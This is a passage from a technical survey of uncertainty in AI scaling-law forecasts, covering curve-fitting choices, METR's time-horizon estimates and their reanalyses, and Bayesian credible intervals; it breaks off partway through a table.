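Alongside their survey of scaling papers, Li and colleagues varied fitting and training choices one at a time. The table gives the smallest and largest optimal model sizes estimated from the resulting fits for Chinchilla's compute, rounded to one digit. The first four rows use the reconstructed Chinchilla runs.

| Choice varied | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
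| Separate exponents, or α = β | 60 billion | 100 billion |
| Starting points of the search | 40 billion | 100 billion |
| Fitting loss | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Which runs to include | 30 billion | 300 billion |
| Whether to count embeddings (runs from Porian and colleagues) | 30 billion | 400 billion |
| Learning rate of the runs (new models) | 50 billion | 3 trillion |

The rows come from different data, so they give only a rough ranking. Li and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in the direction of the changes, but some individual choices shift results in a predictable direction.

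### Which runs to drop

The fitted optimal ratio of tokens to parameters tends to shift toward the ratios of the runs the analyst keeps. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum was below 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOP, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. They recommend training models over a wide range of ratios at each budget, so that the range includes the true optimum.

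Dropping small runs reduces the bias from fitting a curve of the wrong shape, but makes the forecast noisier. The straight line fitted earlier to eight noiseless runs gave a forecast loss of 1.56 at 10^24 FLOP, but the true value was 1.96. Fitting only the four largest runs raises the forecast to 1.74. With noisy data, dropping the other four runs would also raise the standard error of the line from 1.36σ to 2.95σ.

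Adding one or two points to a fit can move the loss floor considerably. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the lowest loss at each budget, then checked it against a new run at 8 × 10^19 FLOP. Adding one point to the fit lowered the floor from 2.01 to 1.78, and adding a second lowered it to 1.68. All three curves pass within about 2% of the new run, but at Chinchilla's compute their printed constants give losses of 2.40, 2.29 and 2.25.

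Excluding runs can be justified. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) left out its runs on the two smallest data budgets because their losses were still falling when training ended, which made the fit unstable. Which results to exclude can also depend on the curve being fitted. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a simple curve to benchmark scores after dropping every result less than five percentage points above chance. For a more flexible curve with bends, it kept every result above chance, because the low scores helped determine the bottom of the curve and improved extrapolation.

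### Log loss, raw loss and the Huber threshold

Fitting the logarithm of the loss gives more weight to runs with low losses. A given error in nats counts four times as much in a squared log residual at a loss of 2 as at a loss of 4. This weighting is appropriate if the noise is proportional to the loss, while raw loss is better if the noise is the same size everywhere. Czech and colleagues examined residuals from six experiments and found little evidence that the noise varied with compute, which slightly favours raw loss.

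They also fitted the same 217 Chinchilla runs with different fitting losses. The last column gives the optimum at Gopher's compute, calculated from their constants. The first row repeats the earlier refit for comparison.

| Fit | Floor | Exponent a | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier refit, 240 runs, Huber on log loss | 1.817 | 0.513 | 18 |
| 217 runs, squared error on raw loss | 1.905 | 0.567 | 6.2 |
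| 217 runs, squared error on log loss | 1.893 | 0.557 | 7.6 |
| 217 runs, Huber loss | 1.827 | 0.557 | 7.0 |

Changing the fitting loss changes the ratio of tokens to parameters by at most about a fifth. The gap from the earlier refit is much larger and probably comes from the five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues removed, since the constants they fitted with the outliers included also give about 6 tokens per parameter. The fitting loss has a clearer effect on the forecast loss. At Gopher's compute, the Huber fit forecasts a loss 0.04 nats lower than the fit that uses squared error on raw loss, mainly because the Huber fit has a lower floor.

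Lowering the Huber threshold δ moves the fit from least squares toward minimizing absolute errors, which reduces the influence of outliers. The chemistry study tried thresholds from 10^−2 to 10^−6 and kept 10^−3 because it gave the best R². R² is a questionable criterion here because it is calculated from squared errors, so a fit that gives outliers less weight scores lower. The scatter among repeated runs, or errors on larger runs held out of the fit, would be a better basis for choosing the threshold.

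### Weights and repeated runs

When all optima are weighted equally, one from a nearly flat IsoFLOP curve counts as much as one from a sharply curved IsoFLOP curve. Porian and colleagues estimated each optimum's uncertainty by adding realistic noise to the losses, then weighted each optimum by the inverse of its variance. This gradually reduces the influence of flat curves, whereas the curvature filter removes them. Whether the weighting raises or lowers the forecast depends on which compute budgets have flat curves.

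Averaging repeated runs also affects the interval. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trained every model five times and fitted the averages. Averaging five independent runs reduces their random scatter by 55%, so a prediction interval for a single large run has to include the scatter that averaging removed.

### Counting embedding parameters

The embedding table, which converts tokens to vectors, makes up a large share of a small model's parameters and a tiny share of a large one's, so counting it is roughly like adding a constant to every model size. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by adding constants from about −40 million to +40 million to the Chinchilla model sizes, the smallest of which was 42 million. Across that range, the fitted α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor from 1.565 to 1.897.

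A power law in N + c has a local slope of α · N/(N + c) against the correct size N. If the sizes include an extra positive constant c, small models appear closer together in log size than they should, so the fit needs a larger exponent to explain the same fall in loss. If β stays at 0.366, the increase in α lowers a from 0.65 to 0.43. Counting more parameters therefore shifts the recommendation for large budgets towards smaller models and more tokens.

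Li and colleagues likewise found that leaving embeddings out of the parameter count changed the scaling law substantially, and more so at larger scales. Leaving them out of the compute count made very little difference. Random errors in model size, by contrast, mainly widened the intervals in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

### Learning rates, schedules and starting points

Learning-rate decay changes the compute-optimal split only modestly, but Porian and colleagues found that it lowered the loss substantially and that the benefit persisted at larger scales. A loss forecast fitted to runs with a constant learning rate will therefore be too high for a large run that uses decay.

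The evidence on tuning is less consistent. Li and colleagues found that choosing the best learning rate from a coarse list for each model made the fit less stable than using one rate for all. They suggest that each model may end up at a different distance from its true optimum, which adds noise. They recommend a fixed rate or one that follows a formula. Porian and colleagues used a formula, which they obtained by tuning models of up to 108 million parameters and fitting a power law for the best learning rate at each size.

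Using losses from the middle of training gives more data points, but researchers disagree about the benefit. According to the actuarial study, Choshen and colleagues (2024) found that it substantially improved accuracy. Li and colleagues found that it only sometimes made fits more stable.

If the search for the best fit stops early, the result stays closer to its starting point. When Li and colleagues started from the original Chinchilla constants, the search ended near them, although searching from a full grid of starting points found a better fit.

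### How often papers report these choices

Readers often cannot tell which choices a paper made. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed:

| Information provided | Papers |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| Description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
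| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Fifteen papers did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute. At most a third of the papers published the results an outsider would need to refit the law directly.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports its fitting choices well in a few lines of its appendix. These give the Huber threshold, the algorithm and the grid of 324 starting points, and state that parameter counts include embeddings. The appendix also identifies a constant that the data cannot determine, because all large values fit equally well.

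### Showing every defensible choice

When several choices are reasonable, an analyst can run all their combinations and publish every result. Steegen and colleagues introduced this as multiverse analysis in 2016, and *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought it to machine learning. That paper re-examined claims about which optimizers work best and found that they depended heavily on the learning rate. A common way to display the results is a specification curve, which, as *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes it, puts the estimates in order and shows the choices behind each one. For a scaling forecast, the steps could be:

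1. List the options for each choice, with a reason for each, before looking at any forecast.
2. Fit every combination, check that each fit has converged and calculate its interval.
3. Plot the forecasts from lowest to highest with their intervals, and mark the options used for each one underneath.
4. For each choice, report how much the forecast changes when only that choice changes.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Two ways of selecting runs, three fitting losses, two sets of weights and two parameter counts make 24. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) had 960 combinations in one analysis and needed six charts to show them. The fourth step matters most in such cases because it identifies which choices need more evidence. In the Chinchilla example, an analyst should examine the outliers before the fitting loss.

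Researchers disagree about what the whole set of results means. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes people who want a joint conclusion or a range of estimates from people who want to know which choices matter. For scaling forecasts, it is safer to use the results to see which choices matter, because they all come from the same runs and how often each result appears depends on which choices the analyst listed. Adding two more Huber thresholds would triple the number of Huber fits without adding any evidence, so the middle 95% of the forecasts is not a 95% interval.

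An analyst who needs a single range can take the lowest lower end and the highest upper end of all the 95% intervals. If at least one combination is sound and its interval has the stated coverage, the combined range contains the true value at least 95% of the time. The range can be very wide, so removing options that evidence has ruled out is useful. For example, combining the last two set-ups of Porian and colleagues gives 70 to 240 billion parameters for Chinchilla's compute. But their experiments also showed that small models trained badly in the untuned set-up, which is a good reason to drop it and keep the range of 70 to 86 billion.

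## Putting an interval on a benchmark trend: METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation, publishes what is probably the best-known trend in AI capability. It first estimates a time horizon for each AI from its successes and failures on a set of tasks. It then fits a line to the horizons by release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. In January 2026, the interval was much wider for the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 than for the doubling time. METR put the horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729, and the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161.

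### From success rates to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time-horizon method. The version in use from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

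METR assumes that an AI's success rate p on a task of length t follows a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t_p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the bracket is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that β, the fitted curve gives success rates of 98% on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks.

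Two constants determine the whole curve, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not separate measurements. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months later, pointed out that better results on hard tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon. The same author estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than the whole suite contains.

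METR chooses h and β to maximize the likelihood of the results. The tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task in this fit by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR gets its intervals from a cluster bootstrap with three levels:

1. Draw 79 families at random with replacement.
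2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each drawn task, draw from the AI's attempts with replacement.
4. Recalculate the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.
5. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The resulting interval describes how much the horizon would vary if METR had used a new set of tasks of the same kind. Most of the width comes from the tasks, because an AI tends to pass or fail a given task consistently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts had the same result throughout, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.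 Eight attempts at one task are therefore much less informative than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

Redrawing at every level makes the intervals slightly too wide, even for a new set of tasks. Each family's average already includes random variation from the tasks that happen to be in it, and redrawing the tasks adds that variation again. If each family had three tasks, and tasks varied as much within a family as families vary from one another, the standard error would be about 8% too large. This excess is small compared with the errors that the bootstrap leaves out.

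### Why the doubling time is less uncertain

METR fits the trend to the logarithm of the horizon by ordinary least squares, using AIs that were state of the art at release. On this scale, an error of a factor of two in a horizon moves its point by one doubling.

Suppose eleven AIs came out 100 days apart, the true doubling time was 131 days, and each horizon had an independent error with a 95% range of a factor of two either way. A factor of two is one doubling, which is 1.96 standard errors, so σ is 0.51 doublings. The shortcut for equal spacing gives Sxx = 100² × 11 × 120/12 = 1.1 million, and the standard error of the slope is 0.51/√Sxx, or 0.00049 doublings a day. The true slope is 1/131 = 0.00763 doublings a day, so the 95% range for the doubling time is about 116 to 150 days, even though each horizon could be off by a factor of two.

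An error shared by all the AIs affects the doubling time even less. If every horizon were ten times too long, the trend line would be too high, but its slope would be the same. The line would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings too early, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling.

The length of the trend also makes its slope less sensitive to errors in individual horizons. GPT-2, from 2019, could do tasks of about two seconds, and the original estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, about 13 doublings more. These two points alone give a doubling time of 189 days, and an error of a factor of two in either figure would change that to 176 or 205 days. The METR author therefore considers the slope of the long-run trend much more reliable than any single horizon.

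Errors that grow with task length do not cancel. Over the example's 1,000 days, horizons grow by 7.6 doublings. If the longest tasks were estimated at twice their true length, the true growth would be about 6.6 doublings and the doubling time about 151 days. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because no one has timed humans on most of the longer tasks.

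METR's logistic fits don't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so a slowdown would show in the plot as AIs arriving later with the same horizons. This weakens the case of some critics who doubt that the straight line is a finding. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new AI that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. The choice of tasks does influence the pace, since steady progress through tasks spread evenly in log length would look exponential. The shape of the trend beyond the data is much less certain. Moss's Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four shapes that fitted equally well.

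### The change of tasks in January 2026

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It also re-tested 14 of the 33 AIs it had measured earlier. The table gives horizons in minutes and doubling times in days, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
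| Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The additional long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, reducing the ratio of its upper end to its lower end from 11.5 to 4.3. The estimate hardly changed. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 changed most, falling to just below its old interval.

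The doubling time fell because the estimated horizons of older AIs got shorter and those of newer AIs got longer, which made the trend line steeper. METR describes the new trend as 20% more rapid. The doubling time is about 21% shorter, but the number of doublings a year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

The new figure of 131 days is inside the old interval, near its lower end of 129. However, the old interval was meant for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks, so their estimates should be closer than the interval suggests. A rough test treats the logarithm of the doubling time as a simple average over tasks. The difference between the averages of two suites with this much overlap would have a standard error 62% as large as the old suite's own. The change from 165 to 131 days is about three of these standard errors, or two if the updated tasks count as new. Different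 AIs and new testing software may explain some of the change, but the calculation supports METR's conclusion that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### Comparing two results on the same tasks

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To check the effect, it ran five AIs on the old tasks with both. When METR compared the scores task by task, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o both did significantly better with Vivaria. Overlapping intervals can hide such a difference. o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria (49 to 171) and 78 with Inspect (39 to 150).

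The horizon intervals include the uncertainty from choosing the tasks, but both runs used the same tasks. METR notes that the intervals therefore overstate the variance between runs. An analyst testing whether a new prompt or tool changed the result on these tasks should keep the tasks fixed and resample only the attempts.

To compare two AIs on tasks in general, an analyst must refit both to each draw of tasks, as with the linked curves earlier. If each log horizon has standard error σ and the errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 0.63σ when ρ = 0.8 and 1.41σ when the errors are independent. METR's bootstrap for single horizons treats each AI separately, so an analyst cannot recover this smaller error from the two published intervals. The METR author says that relative comparisons are a bit more precise than the error bars suggest, but still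 thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new AI is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### When an AI solves most of the tasks

Estimating an AI's time horizon requires tasks well beyond that horizon, which the AI usually fails. METR's suite had almost no such tasks for Opus 4.6. The fitted curve predicts that it would succeed more than a third of the time even on tasks as long as the longest in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

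A rough calculation shows why having so few long tasks makes the horizon estimate imprecise. On the logistic curve near the horizon, a change of Δ in the success rate changes the log horizon by Δ/(0.25β). With β = 0.6, one percentage point changes the horizon by about 7%. If the 31 tasks of eight hours or more each supply one independent pass or fail, at a success rate near one half, the 95% range for that rate is ±18 percentage points, or about a factor of three either way in the horizon.

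The published interval is more lopsided. Its lower bound is a factor of 2.4 below the estimate, and its upper bound is a factor of 5.5 above. When a resample leaves out several of the tasks that the AI failed, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task, where no data constrain it. At the lower end, the tasks of one to eight hours still constrain the curve.

By the same calculation, one long task shifts the horizon by about 24%. METR's Joel Becker described an even larger effect to Lee when the estimate for Opus 4.6 was still about 14.5 hours, saying that adding or removing one task might have produced something like 8 or 20 hours instead. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its plot that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

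Longer tasks would solve the statistical problem, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would spend several weeks on one.

### A penalty, other curves and noisy lengths

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Barry examined the choices that METR's bootstrap keeps fixed. The note uses Opus 4.6 as its main example because that model was closest to the end of the task suite.

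| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower for recent AIs |
| Using another success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent AIs |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent AIs |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower for the best AIs, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

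Until 3 March 2026, METR's code mistakenly subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the likelihood it maximized. Such penalties, called regularisation, are commonly used to keep fitted constants small. This one made every curve shallower than the data warranted. For a strong AI, most of the data are on tasks shorter than the horizon, and a shallower curve through them reaches 50% at a longer task length. Weak AIs tended to get horizons that were too short, because most of their data are on tasks longer than the horizon. Correcting the mistake lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.

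Even without the penalty, the logistic curve is sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A curve with a horizon of 12 hours and β = 1 predicts that an AI will fail a one-minute task about once in 700 attempts, so after a few careless failures, a flatter curve fits the data better. Barry showed this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Opus 4.6's record became strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

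Barry tried about ten other methods, including least squares, local averages and curves that allow occasional failures on easy tasks. To compare them, he left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the other families. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI predicted best on both measures he used. With that curve, his figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, about 30% below METR's estimate.

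Task lengths are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of single human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, so an AI that solves a task recorded as 20 hours may have solved one that takes 10. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the fitted horizon grew, and extrapolated back to no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

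The result for public tasks depends on even less evidence. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference comes from a few machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at two of these, while Opus 4.5 had passed either none or a quarter of its attempts at each. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. He suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

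Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the horizon inside the published interval, and that the selection of tasks, which the bootstrap covers, is the largest source of uncertainty. Both points are fair, but an interval from 5 to 66 hours excludes very little, and most of the changes move the estimate in the same direction. With the noise correction, four versions of the analysis give 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes on all tasks, and 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes on private ones. For Opus 4.6, a single estimate nearer 7 or 8 hours than 12 is probably better.

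### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Using METR's data on 26 AIs, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether difficulty for an AI really rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the logistic formula with

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where α is the AI's ability and f is a smooth, rising curve called a spline, which they fitted to the data. All the AIs share β and f, so only α differs between them. A second version also gave every task its own difficulty, allowed tasks in one family to be hard or easy together, and allowed repeated attempts to have correlated results.

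They divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both versions scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their measures. METR had considered a spline earlier but didn't use one. Its reasons included that the suite had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra constants, and that the bootstrap already required about 300,000 logistic fits. Barry tried a separate spline for each AI and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think the shared curve made the difference because it draws on results from every AI at once.

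The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the improvement in prediction was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these AIs' new horizons lie outside the original 95% intervals, which METR calculated using a straight line in every refit.

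On a flat stretch, a small error in an AI's ability becomes a large error in its horizon, so intervals in that range should be wider than a straight line makes them. The problem is less serious for METR's overall picture of progress. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the fitted abilities instead of the horizons, and the abilities, suitably rescaled, were almost identical to METR's estimates. They suggest that METR may have been measuring a general ability well, even where its conversion into minutes was off, and they do not challenge the exponential growth.

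### Carrying the uncertainty in human times into the trend

METR's bootstrap also treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is a reanalysis that removes this assumption. It accounts for tasks with few human attempts, tasks that nobody completed, and failed attempts.

Including the noise in human times made the intervals for horizons 14% wider. If this noise is independent of the error that the bootstrap already measured, the variances add, and the total is 1.14², or 1.30, times the bootstrap variance. The noise alone then has about 30% of the bootstrap variance, or 55% of the bootstrap standard error. It adds little to the total width because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks.

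A systematic error in the human times matters much more. If they were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, that would move the date of a forecast by about five months. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

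METR deliberately left these failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. It also expects its human times to be too long, because its testers come to each task without background, while a professional doing similar work at their own job would already know the project. These two effects bias the human times in opposite directions, and a bootstrap cannot determine which is larger.

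In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This agrees with METR's earlier finding that adding independent noise to the human times had minimal impact. ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could change the trend. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If so, the times for hard tasks would be shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them, so recent AIs would have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

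### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November 2026, and its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks it expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AIs remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

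The report includes a section of robustness checks, one appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people, and another on diagnostics for the horizons. Diagnostics are particularly important when a suite grows. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that difficulty might not keep rising linearly with log time on longer tasks, and that checks based on a linear model would not detect a new flat stretch. To judge the interval on a very long horizon, a reader needs to know how many tasks are longer than the horizon, how many families they come from and how many of them people completed.

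Newsroom America reports that one of the tasks requiring judgement was to design new evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored the AIs' designs found none useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An interval computed by resampling software tasks does not cover such differences between types of task. In earlier work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, a gap wider than the whole interval for Opus 4.6.

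## Bayesian intervals and the choice of curve shape

METR estimates each AI's horizon first and then fits the trend, taking the task lengths and the shape of the trend as given. A Bayesian analysis can estimate all the unknowns together, so that uncertainty about a task or a horizon carries through to the forecast date. But the analyst has to state a prior for every unknown, and where the data are weak, the prior determines much of the interval.

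### From prior to forecast

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a set of constants after the analyst has seen the data, known as the posterior:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

For a power law with a floor, the unknowns are the floor, the amplitude, the exponent and the scatter σ of single runs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a prior for each unknown. A log-normal prior, for example, keeps the floor above zero.
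2. Draw several thousand sets of constants from the posterior. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of the constants in proportion to its posterior probability.
3. Run several of these walks, called chains, from different starting points, and check that they agree.
4. Calculate the forecast from every set of constants and take percentiles. For a prediction interval, add random noise to each forecast, using that set's own σ.

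Each draw is a complete curve, so the forecast reflects the trade-off between floor and exponent. Because σ varies between draws, the interval also widens when there are few runs from which to estimate σ. For the straight line through eight runs, flat priors on the line's constants and on ln σ reproduce the t interval exactly, so this method avoids the uncorrected bootstraps' error of making the interval too narrow.

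### How the prior can set the loss floor

In the earlier seven-run example, the true floor is 2.0, and the data alone give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.12. Suppose the analyst believes before seeing the data that the floor is near 1.7. If the prior and the likelihood are both roughly normal, the posterior mean is an average of 1.7 and 2.0, each weighted by one over its squared standard error. The table gives the resulting 95% credible intervals.

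| Prior for the floor | Runs with 0.5% scatter | Runs with 1% scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.76–2.24 | 1.52–2.48 |
| 1.7, standard deviation 0.3 | 1.74–2.18 | 1.51–2.25 |
| 1.7, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.67–1.97 | 1.56–1.92 |

With the confident prior, the interval excludes the true floor in both columns. When the runs are noisier, the prior's weight rises from 60% to 86%, and the interval moves further from the true floor but widens only slightly. A reader who saw only the bottom row might think the runs had determined the floor quite well.

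The closer the posterior is to the prior, the less the data contributed. The analyst can also shift the prior, double its width, refit and report how far the forecast moves. Drawing curves from the prior before fitting shows whether the prior already favours one answer.

### A Bayesian fit to 138 chemistry models

Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, fitted the Chinchilla formula this way to models that learn from text descriptions of molecules. They trained 138 models with 393,000 to 603 million parameters. A full grid over model size, data and training settings would have needed more than 6,000 runs, so many of their models had poor learning rates or layer shapes. They handled this by multiplying the predicted loss by a penalty for each setting λ:

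exp(c · (ln λ − ln λ*)²)

They estimated the best value λ* and the strength c together with the scaling law. Porian and colleagues had shown that untuned small runs can badly distort a scaling law, and this model is meant to correct the distortion without tuning every size. Sampling took less than one CPU-hour. They used eight chains and required an R̂ of at most 1.01, where R̂ compares variation between chains with variation within them.

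The ratio α/β determines how fast training data should grow with model size. They considered their estimate of it precise enough to guide their largest run, but the floor remained uncertain. The table compares three versions of the model, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. WAIC estimates how well a model would predict new data, and lower values are better.

| Version | Floor | α/β | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
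| Penalties multiplied | 0.0020 (0.0001–0.0077) | 1.75 (1.34–2.2) | −517 |
| Penalties added | 0.0044 (0.0001–0.0171) | 1.35 (0.95–1.82) | −464 |
| No penalties | 0.0299 (0.0097–0.0443) | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | −453 |

Leaving out the penalties raises the floor 15-fold, and the floor's new interval does not overlap the one in the first row. The last two intervals for the ratio include 1, which is close to the usual value for language models, yet Wadell and colleagues conclude that all their versions support a ratio well away from that value. Their conclusion depends on the multiplied penalties, which do predict better.

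Their priors also affected the result. For the floor, the prior put 95% of its probability between 0.0002 and 0.5. The runs ruled out the higher values but could not distinguish among values near zero. The lower end of the posterior is therefore even lower than the prior's, and it comes almost entirely from the prior. For the amplitude A, they centred a wide prior on values from language models, with a 95% range from about 10 to 25,000. The posterior mean was 81,000, well above that range, so the prior probably pulled A and its exponent down.

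They tested a different prior for the noise and got comparable results. Every version in their table of priors uses the same prior for the floor, even though they describe that prior as slightly optimistic. Testing it would have been more useful for anyone forecasting the loss of a very large model.

### Pooling several ladders

A developer with only a few models in a family can use information from other families to fit a scaling law. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that fitting one law to every family can reduce accuracy because it does not account for systematic differences between them. However, fitting each family separately gives very wide intervals for families with few models.

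A Bayesian model can take a middle course by treating each family's exponent as a draw from a common distribution. Suppose a short ladder gives an exponent of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.06, and exponents in other families average 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The ladder's own estimate then gets a weight of

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.06²) = 0.1

The pooled exponent is 0.346, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 from the ladder alone. Pooling improves the estimate if the new family resembles the others, but the interval may be far too narrow if the family uses a new architecture or training method. With only three or four families, the spread between them is poorly known, so the prior on that spread determines how much the model pools.

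### A network trained on simulated curves

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, replaced the sampler with a neural network. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves from a prior, hid the later part of each, and trained a transformer to predict the hidden points. The trained network takes the known points of a real curve as input and outputs a probability distribution for each later point in one pass. These distributions approximate the Bayesian answer for the prior that generated the artificial curves, and the analyst never has to write that prior as a formula.

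Their prior mixes three kinds of curve: smooth declines, declines with one to three sudden changes of slope, and curves that fall, rise and fall again. The third kind represents double descent, in which a model's error rises for a while as the model or data set grows.

They tested the network on 324 real curves and scored it by the average log of the probability density it assigned to the measured values. On image tasks it scored 3.33, compared with 3.02 for the best MCMC fit of a fixed formula, so its density was about 36% higher at a typical point. It also scored higher on average on language tasks, but MCMC with a fixed formula did better on machine translation, where the curves were simple. The network's coverage was less impressive, with a mean squared gap between stated and actual coverage of 0.05 to 0.11, equivalent to a typical gap of 23 to 34 percentage points.

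Lee and colleagues also retrained the network with different priors, which is a direct test of prior sensitivity.

| Curves in the prior | Score, language | Score, double descent |
|---|---|---|
| One simple formula | 1.57 | −1.71 |
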